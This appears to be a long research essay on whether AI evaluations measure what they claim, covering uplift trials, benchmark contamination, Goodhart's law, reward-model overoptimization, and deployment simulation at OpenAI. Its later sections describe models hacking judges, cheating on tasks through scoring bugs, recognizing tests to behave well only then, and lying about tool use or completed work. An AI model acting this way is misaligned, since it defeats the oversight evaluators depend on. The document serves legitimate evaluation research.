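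These results may not hold for later models. Participants had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The models often gave wrong answers in one of the tasks. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, though it wouldn't necessarily improve a novice's manual skill. Novices may also get better at using AI. Hong and colleagues say their result isn't an estimate of the worst-case risk.

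The trial is also a proxy for what a real attacker could do. It supplied a working laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made success easier. A real attacker, however, might have more time, training or help from other people.

### Experienced developers in their own projects

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools save time on real software work. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%. At the time, models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

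The trial involved 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% |
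| Machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

AI slowed the developers down, but afterward they still believed that it had saved them time. This makes user satisfaction a doubtful proxy for productivity.

The developers were better at forecasting which tasks would take longer. Across tasks, forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Such forecasts can still be wrong about whether AI helps. Suppose three tasks would take 1, 2 and 4 hours without AI, and AI makes each take 20% longer. A developer who expects each to take 20% less time with AI predicts 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 hours, which correlates perfectly with the actual times of 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 hours. Surrogate endpoints in medicine can fail in the same way, by predicting patients' outcomes without predicting a treatment's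 effect on those outcomes.

The slowdown was probably due partly to the projects the developers worked on, which had more than a million lines of code on average, high standards and many unwritten conventions. The developers knew these projects well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues say that AI might still save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code.

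The size of the slowdown is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The p-value is about 0.03, so a difference this large would arise about 3% of the time if AI had no effect. The *Principles and Guidelines* set a threshold of 0.005 for accepting a new causal claim. The evidence against a 24% saving is much stronger than the evidence for any slowdown.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. In METR's (2026) raw results, ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

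METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the effect, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the others, saving 20% overall. If she holds back those four tasks, the trial will find no saving.

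METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than the raw results show. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made them choosier. Some worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which made their time hard to measure. When a tool is popular, fewer people will accept being in the control group, which can make its effect harder to measure directly.

### Code that passes its tests but not a review

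METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written fixes for issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers rejected many that had passed the automated tests. The models scored about 24 points lower under maintainer review than on the tests after METR adjusted for noise in the maintainers' decisions, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the automated tests don't check.

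Progress on the tests therefore didn't always make the code more acceptable. Claude Opus 4 produced many more fixes that passed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have accepted only slightly more of its fixes. Most of the improvement came from replacing fixes that failed the tests with fixes that passed but had poor code quality. This is still progress, because a developer may find it easier to tidy working code than to repair broken code.

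METR also found that scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than on the tests, but this trend is much less certain than the gap itself. Among models that led the benchmark when they came out, the difference was 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

The tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers write tests to check their own change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR checked 27 issues for this and found a wrongly rejected fix in only one. With so few issues, the true rate could still be nearly one in five.

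### Attitudes and actions in persuasion studies

Studies of AI persuasion usually ask people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Agreement is easy to measure, but a campaign may care more about what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both agreement and action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to visit a separate website and give their name and email address.

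The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the versions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The two effects correlated at 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment, and at 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other.

With 15 combinations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate link remains possible. But other results also suggest the two effects have different causes. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but produced the fewest additional signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already did. A campaign that chose its strategy by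 attitude scores could easily have chosen the worst one for collecting signatures.

In one study, AI outperformed professional fundraisers both at changing attitudes and at raising money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people, including professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. AI changed attitudes more than the canvassers did. In a separate experiment with real money, it was also more than three times as effective at raising donations to Save the Children.

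This is the clearest case here of a proxy that correctly predicted the winner, but it is only one comparison, and chance alone would get that right half the time. It may also be easier to distinguish AI from people than one AI strategy from another. The strategies in the petition study were all fairly effective, raising signatures by 16.2 to 23.7 points.

Attitude scores may even have been right for the wrong reason. AI seems to change attitudes more than people do because it supplies more information. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, its advantage over specially coached elite debaters disappeared. But in the petition study, information didn't explain why people signed. If the same is true of donations, AI's advantage in fundraising had another cause, and attitude scores might not predict which of two AI systems raises more money.

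### A protocol for validating proxy tasks

For dangerous capabilities, evaluators can't run the final comparison, because nobody should ask volunteers to build a weapon. Vaccaro and colleagues propose validating harmless proxy tasks on other tasks first. They define the uplift ratio as

$$U = \frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}.$$

Their protocol has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of tasks, each with a proxy and a target.
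2. Measure uplift on both tasks in each pair, and rate how similar the tasks are in features such as the expertise, tools and time they need.
3. Calculate the correlation between proxy uplift and target uplift across the pairs, and require at least 0.25.
4. Fit a formula that predicts from a pair's similarity whether the proxy will be valid.

Evaluators could then apply the formula to a target that is too dangerous to test. This would be better than assuming that a proxy works, and Vaccaro and colleagues present the details as an example for others to refine. But a correlation of 0.25 leaves about 94% of the variance in target uplift unexplained. In their main text, they suggest a stricter standard, an $R^2$ above 0.25. This requires a correlation above 0.5, but still leaves up to 75% of the variance unexplained.

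The correlation between uplift on proxies and uplift on targets can be measured across pairs of tasks or across models. Across pairs of tasks, it shows whether AI helps more on targets whose proxies show more uplift. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model needs the correlation across models, which shows whether the models that help most on the proxy also help most on the target. Measuring it requires uplift figures from several models on the same pair of tasks.

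Suppose an evaluator has such figures, and both kinds of uplift follow a bell curve across models. The table shows how well the proxy would identify the 10% of models with the highest target uplift.

| Correlation across models | Most dangerous tenth caught by flagging the top tenth on the proxy | Share of all models to flag to catch 90% of the most dangerous tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 79% |
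| 0.5 | 32% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 69% | 19% |

If the proxy's correlation with danger is 0.25, flagging the tenth of models that score highest on it catches only about twice as many of the most dangerous models as flagging a tenth at random. Catching nearly all of them requires flagging most of the models, so the proxy saves little work.

Vaccaro and colleagues take 0.25 from standards in behavioural science. A measure that weak can help an employer who hires many people and cares about their average performance, but it is a poor basis for approving a model when a single mistake could be catastrophic. The choice of 0.25 conflicts with their own statistical advice to treat a missed danger as worse than a false alarm.

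One good defence of the low threshold is that uplift studies are often small, and noise lowers the measured correlation. If half of the variance in each measured uplift were noise, even a perfect proxy would show a correlation of only 0.5, and a measured 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.5. The threshold might therefore be reasonable for discarding useless proxies, but approving a proxy should require a higher correlation, corrected for noise and with a narrow confidence interval.

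The formula based on similarity is untested too. In a worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues rate two biosecurity tasks as 0.78 similar and get an 88% chance that the proxy is valid:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.75 + 1.59 \times 0.78)}} \approx 0.88.$$

The values 0.75 and 1.59 are illustrative, and real values would have to come from data. With the illustrative values, a proxy with zero similarity to its target would still have a 68% chance of being valid.

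Collecting those data would take a lot of work. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from zero with 95% power, the level that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for uplift studies, takes about 200 pairs of tasks, with uplift measured on both tasks in each pair. Their list of public evaluations on harmful tasks has nine entries, and several of those don't report an uplift ratio.

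## What happens when developers or models respond to the test

Once vendors learn that the support firm chooses agents by a one-hour test, they will start working on the test. The firm's calibration set comes from before anyone did this, so the correlation in it may not last. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. *Goodhart's law* is better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. (A "target" in this slogan is something people aim at, not the property they want to know.)

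The slogan leaves out how much worse the measure gets. People who optimize a measure sometimes get less than they hoped for, and sometimes end up worse off than if they hadn't optimized it.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure and a goal can come apart.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. For example, the best of ten agents on the one-hour test will usually do worse at work than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The problem occurs with any imperfect measure, but it is the easiest variant to deal with because the firm can predict the shortfall and adjust the score for it.

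In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Customers may prefer 150-word replies to 50-word ones. If the firm trains an agent to score well with a model judge trained on such replies, the agent may write 2,000 words. The firm can't correct for this using ordinary replies, because they don't show where longer stops being better.

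*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Suppose customers who write "thank you" renew more often, because they write it when the agent has solved their problem. If the firm has its agent ask every customer to write it, more customers will, but renewals won't increase.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different goals. For example, a vendor might train its agent on leaked test tickets, or a model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them. A vendor paid for each closed ticket might likewise build an agent that closes tickets before solving the problem.

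### A high correlation can hide a useless top score

Heavy selection on a measure can merely disappoint or do harm, depending largely on how extreme the measure's errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the score equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is weak. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

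For example, suppose the quality of support agents follows a bell curve with an average of 60 points and a standard deviation of 10. The test measures quality perfectly for 99% of agents. The other 1% have a bug that gives them a score of 100 whatever their quality. Across all agents, the test correlates with quality at 0.92, which is higher than almost any correlation in the hiring or benchmark studies. The table shows how many points above average the top scorer's quality will be.

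| Agents tested | Expected gain from the test | Expected gain from knowing true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | About 0 | 32.4 |

With ten agents, there is a 90% chance that none has the bug, so the test works well. With 1,000 agents, some will almost certainly have it, and the firm will pick one of those. Testing more agents therefore makes the choice worse here, whereas in the earlier bell-curve example it always helped, though by less and less. The firm could not foresee this from the correlation.

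### Optimizing against a reward model

Developers optimize for a measure far more strongly when they train a model to score well on it. Many chatbots learn from a *reward model*, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what this does to the true quality of the answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

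1. Use the gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, to label 100,000 pairs of answers with the better answer in each pair.
2. Train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. Optimize a language model against a proxy. One method, best-of-$n$, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other, reinforcement learning, changes the language model itself.
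4. Score the resulting answers with the gold model.

As the optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers is from the original one. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the improvement in the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

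$\alpha$ describes how much the optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Each method has its own values of both. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The whole improvement is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-$n$ and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

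For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows very slowly with $n$. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, with quality in standard deviations, the answer picked from 10 is 0.90 better than a typical answer. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and is still 1.16 with 60,000. The developer would have to generate about 200 billion answers to lose all of it. Picking among finished answers therefore applies fairly mild pressure. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model, because each step starts where the last one ended.

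Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy models and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. This comparison covered only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point worked like stopping early, and didn't produce better answers at any given distance.

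Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall on its own. If the proxy were the gold score plus bell-curve noise, answers with higher proxy scores would always have higher gold scores on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They doubt their models were capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

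The experiment also leaves out the difference between the gold model and what people want. A human labeller may prefer an answer that only looks correct, and a proxy that copied her preferences perfectly would still reward such answers.

### What later experiments confirmed and changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that over-optimization still occurs with three of these methods, in models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters.

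In other experiments, true quality doesn't even rise at first. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a model judge accepted their answers. The judge received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) after 150 training steps. The second column shows how often, before training, the judge rated a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

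| Judge | Judge's accuracy at ranking answers | Problems solved, before → after | Answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 76% | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |

The acceptance rate under the OLMo judge made training look completely successful, even as the model lost nearly all its abilities. The accepted wrong answers were often fluent. In one from the larger model, every step is right except the last, which adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

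As a control, Wang repeated the training but rewarded the models for matching the correct answers. The larger model then improved by about 5 points, which it hadn't done under any judge. The smaller one didn't detectably improve, so its failure to learn can't be blamed on the judges. But it still solved 32% of the problems at the end, so the collapse to 2% seems to be due to the judge.

Judges that initially ranked answers more accurately tended to be harder to fool. Across 12 combinations of judge and model, this initial accuracy correlated at −0.69 with how deeply training eventually fooled the judge, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from −0.94 to −0.14. The experiments used small models on one kind of task, and the results may differ for a leading model with a leading judge.

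The judge with the highest accuracy on a fixed test is not always the best one for training a model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared creative-writing judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. Both kinds learned from the labels of a large reference model, which also served as the measure of true quality. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train writing models, the ones without reasoning produced better peak results in seven of eight matched comparisons.

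When the judges had 4 billion parameters, the writing model trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writing model whose reasoning judge had received no special training was ahead, at 542. The model trained by the judge without reasoning peaked at 961.

A judge's accuracy on old stories doesn't show which mistakes it makes on the new stories that training produces. However, the result is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the reference model was itself a judge without reasoning, so it may miss the same flaws as the judges that won. When Raychev and colleagues used a different reference model in a follow-up, the results were inconclusive.

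### Training on public benchmarks

Developers can contaminate a benchmark without targeting it. The 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects that developers commonly use as training data, so a model's training data may already include the solutions.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for signs that models had seen the test's tasks in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

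Those tasks were nearly impossible because the scoring was also faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix and rejected other working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

That makes about 82 bad tasks out of 500. A system that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could easily reflect more memorization rather than better programming. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

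OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI-assisted reviewers then judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least about a third of the broken tasks. This doesn't prove that the model had seen the answers, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too easy.

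### Testing many variants in private

A developer can also get a flattering score without training on the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. They found that a few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

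If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would still be about two standard errors too high by luck, or about 10 points if the standard error is 5. The leaderboard's operators objected to a simulation in the paper that made a similar assumption. Real variants differ in quality, and it is fair for a developer to release its best one.

Both sides are partly right. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top variant will then score about 22 points above the average variant, of which about 18 are real and 4 are luck. New votes after the release would gradually remove the luck, but they help only if the developer releases the variant that people voted on. Meta's highly ranked version of Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower.

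### When models cheat

A capable agent may find a way to pass a task without doing it, for example by exploiting an error in the scoring program. Training can unintentionally encourage this, because the agent earns the same reward either way. Such shortcuts can also do damage outside the test, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

Cheating makes even a simple capability score hard to interpret. METR summarizes a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

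A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. For example, a model might solve 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 30 and fail the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 40% figure may be too low, because the model could perhaps have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. The 57% figure is right only if the model would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

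The lowest of the three rates is the safest estimate of what work the model can do. To judge whether the model can be trusted, the 30 tasks it cheated on are more informative than any of the rates.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Their claim that success proves a capability holds only if the evaluator also checks that the model didn't cheat or remember the answer.

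### When models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for tests of trustworthiness. In one OpenAI training run, the measured rate of such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Researchers usually detect it by reading a model's written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it.

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently, and the effect on the results depends on which tests it recognizes. Suppose a support agent would break the firm's rules in 50 of 1,000 situations in real use, but it recognizes 206 of 1,000 matching tests and follows the rules in all of those. If the 206 are a random selection, the evaluator will see about 40 violations instead of 50, and the test is still useful. If the agent recognizes tests because they contain an unusually tempting opportunity to break the rules, all 50 violations could be among the 206,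 in which case the evaluator would see none.

This second case is worrying because evaluators often design tests around such opportunities. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a test can expose a badly behaved model but can't establish that a model is well behaved. They also discuss training a model further to make it show abilities it is hiding. This may work if people can supply examples of the skill, but they can't do so for an attack that no human has thought of.

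### The Human Substitution Test

The Human Substitution Test, a thought experiment from 2026, is a way to judge an evaluation before running it. The evaluator imagines replacing the AI with a competent person who knows she might be tested and has plans of her own. If the evaluation wouldn't work on her, it works on an AI only while the AI is unable or unwilling to defeat it.

A translation exam works even when the translator knows she is being tested, because she has every reason to show how well she knows French. A review of an employee's work is less reliable, because she will be more careful with work that her manager is likely to check. An exam to find out whether a bookkeeper will steal when nobody is looking seems almost hopeless, so employers rely instead on cameras, audits and rules that require two signatures. Societies use elections, courts and term limits to constrain people with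 great power.

The argument applies to any system that can take into account that tests exist, may have goals that differ from the evaluator's, and can adjust its behaviour, whether or not it thinks like a person. The system doesn't need to identify individual tests, because it could behave well whenever a test is possible. Much simpler machines, with no plans of their own, can also defeat an evaluation. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them.

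One objection is that people do rely on evidence of honesty. A professor may stop checking the work of a student who has reported her results honestly for years, and parents in a small town hire the teenager with a reputation for being dependable. Defenders of the thought experiment can accept this and reply that a long record is very different from an exam. No honesty exam is comparable to a driving test. Employers do use integrity tests, but these predict recorded misconduct only weakly, which on balance supports the defenders.

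Track records are also harder to rely on for AI systems, partly because vendors replace their agents so often. Another reason is that a strategic agent could handle 10,000 small refunds honestly because cheating on them isn't worth the risk. That record would be weak evidence of how it would behave with access to the company's bank account.

In other ways, AI systems are easier to test than people. An evaluator can erase an agent's memory and repeat a test with one detail changed. She can control what the agent knows about its situation, look for signs of deception inside the model, and run tests that would be illegal or cruel with a person. Chen and colleagues' scheme of repeated tests that look like real use depends on this kind of control.

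But a capable AI might also notice statistical oddities in a test that a person would miss, and its copies might leave each other information in shared files. For long tasks, imitating real use convincingly requires years of emails, working accounts and current news, which may cost more than the test is worth. The Human Substitution Test therefore seems too pessimistic about short tasks that evaluators can imitate well, and about right for the long, high-stakes work where trust matters most.

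### Hidden tests, unlike proxies and withheld measures

The most direct remedy for contamination is to keep the questions secret. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately. For tests that must be online, it suggests passwords and *canary strings*, which are unique pieces of text that let developers find the test in their training data and remove it. Canary strings work only if developers filter for them.

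Even a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer that submits 27 variants learns which one scores best without seeing any questions. Evaluators can limit the number of attempts or replace the questions regularly. If they replace the questions, they also need to run some older models on the new set to tell whether scores rose because the models improved or because the questions got easier. Keeping the questions secret does little to prevent evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize that it is being tested even when the questions are new to it.

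Another remedy is to use several measures that fail in different ways. In the example where 1% of agents have a bug that gives them full marks, choosing among 1,000 agents gained nothing. Suppose the firm adds a second, equally accurate test, which also has a bug affecting 1% of agents, and the firm counts only the lower of each agent's two scores. An agent then benefits only if it has both bugs. If the bugs are independent, the expected gain from choosing among 1,000 agents rises from about 0 to 29 points, out of a possible 32. If the same agents have both bugs, the second test adds nothing.

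Different measures often fail in the same ways. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), combining several reward models reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it, and answers that fool one judge can also fool judges from other model families. Some judges have rewarded answers that contained only punctuation. A test that runs the agent's code and a customer who uses the result are less likely to be wrong in the same way than two language models are.

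Developers can also refresh the measure during training by collecting new human judgements and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from eight to sixteen, but requires only one more reward model instead of eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization but helps less with each round.

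The remaining option is to keep at least one measure out of training. If a developer trains a model against a detector of dishonest answers, the model may become honest or may learn to write dishonest answers that the detector misses, and the detector can't distinguish these outcomes. A second detector that the developer never trains against could distinguish them. But the developer can't directly use the second detector to fix the problem it reveals. If the developer keeps changing the training until the second detector finds nothing, the developer is selecting on that detector too. This selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training against the detector, as the best-of-$n$ results suggest, but it adds up over many attempts.

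None of these remedies helps if the test never required the skill. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that people can come to define a capability by whatever its benchmark rewards, so that nobody notices what is missing. He proposes that benchmark designers first state what the capability requires and then check whether a system without the capability could pass. He doesn't test this conceptual argument on models, but the check takes little work compared with building a benchmark that turns out to be useless.

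The support firm could hold back some tickets when choosing an agent, then run only the winner on them. It should expect a somewhat lower score. If the winner scored 75% when the average was 60%, and scores on different sets of tickets correlate at 0.7, the second score would be expected to fall to about 70% simply because the winner's luck on the first set would not carry over. A drop to 50% would be hard to explain by luck, and the firm should then ask whether the vendor had seen the original tickets.

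## Records of deployed systems

The support firm could build a test from its own records instead of writing new test tickets. It could take conversations between customers and last year's agent, cut each one off after a customer's message, and have the new agent write the next reply. The test would then have the same mix of requests that customers actually make. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described tests of this kind, called *production evaluations*. They call the later version *deployment simulation* and have compared its predictions with what happened after release.

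### Predicted and observed misbehaviour in ChatGPT

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations at random and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have a model judge check the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
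4. After the release, apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

For GPT-5.4, the team committed to its predictions before looking at the real rates, though it revised them once after the model's release. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

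| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common.

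Across 60 predictions for three models, predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, but the data didn't support this (p = 0.66).

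The simulation did better than a prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because a prediction of no change is bound to be off by at least that factor in those categories. Also, nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

Predicting the direction of a change is a fairer test. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content over three releases. OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused problems before, got 7 right. Three of its six misses involved extremist content, which those prompts never elicited from any of the models.

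To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the largest errors remained, so most of them came from differences between the simulated and real software rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

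The observed rates are only a proxy for the true rates. The same model judge graded both the simulated and the real replies, so if it misses half the lies in each set, the rates still agree. For some categories, the judge also relies on the graded model's written reasoning, which may not reveal its intentions.

Replayed conversations have the advantage that models rarely classify them as tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both simulated and real conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

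An agent is harder to simulate because it changes files and uses websites, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They then showed a model one real and one simulated recording and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator a copy of the code, past tool responses and other help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

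Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### Extrapolating from a small test to rare events

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million messages has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of a million messages, but it would happen about 100 times a day in a deployed system that handles a billion messages a day.

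Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures without observing any. A model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses 9,999 times may succeed on the next attempt. They call the chance that a query $x$ produces the bad behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, $p(x)$. Even when every reply in a test is harmless, the test can show which queries came closest to producing the behaviour.

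They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi(x) = -\log(-\log p(x)),$$

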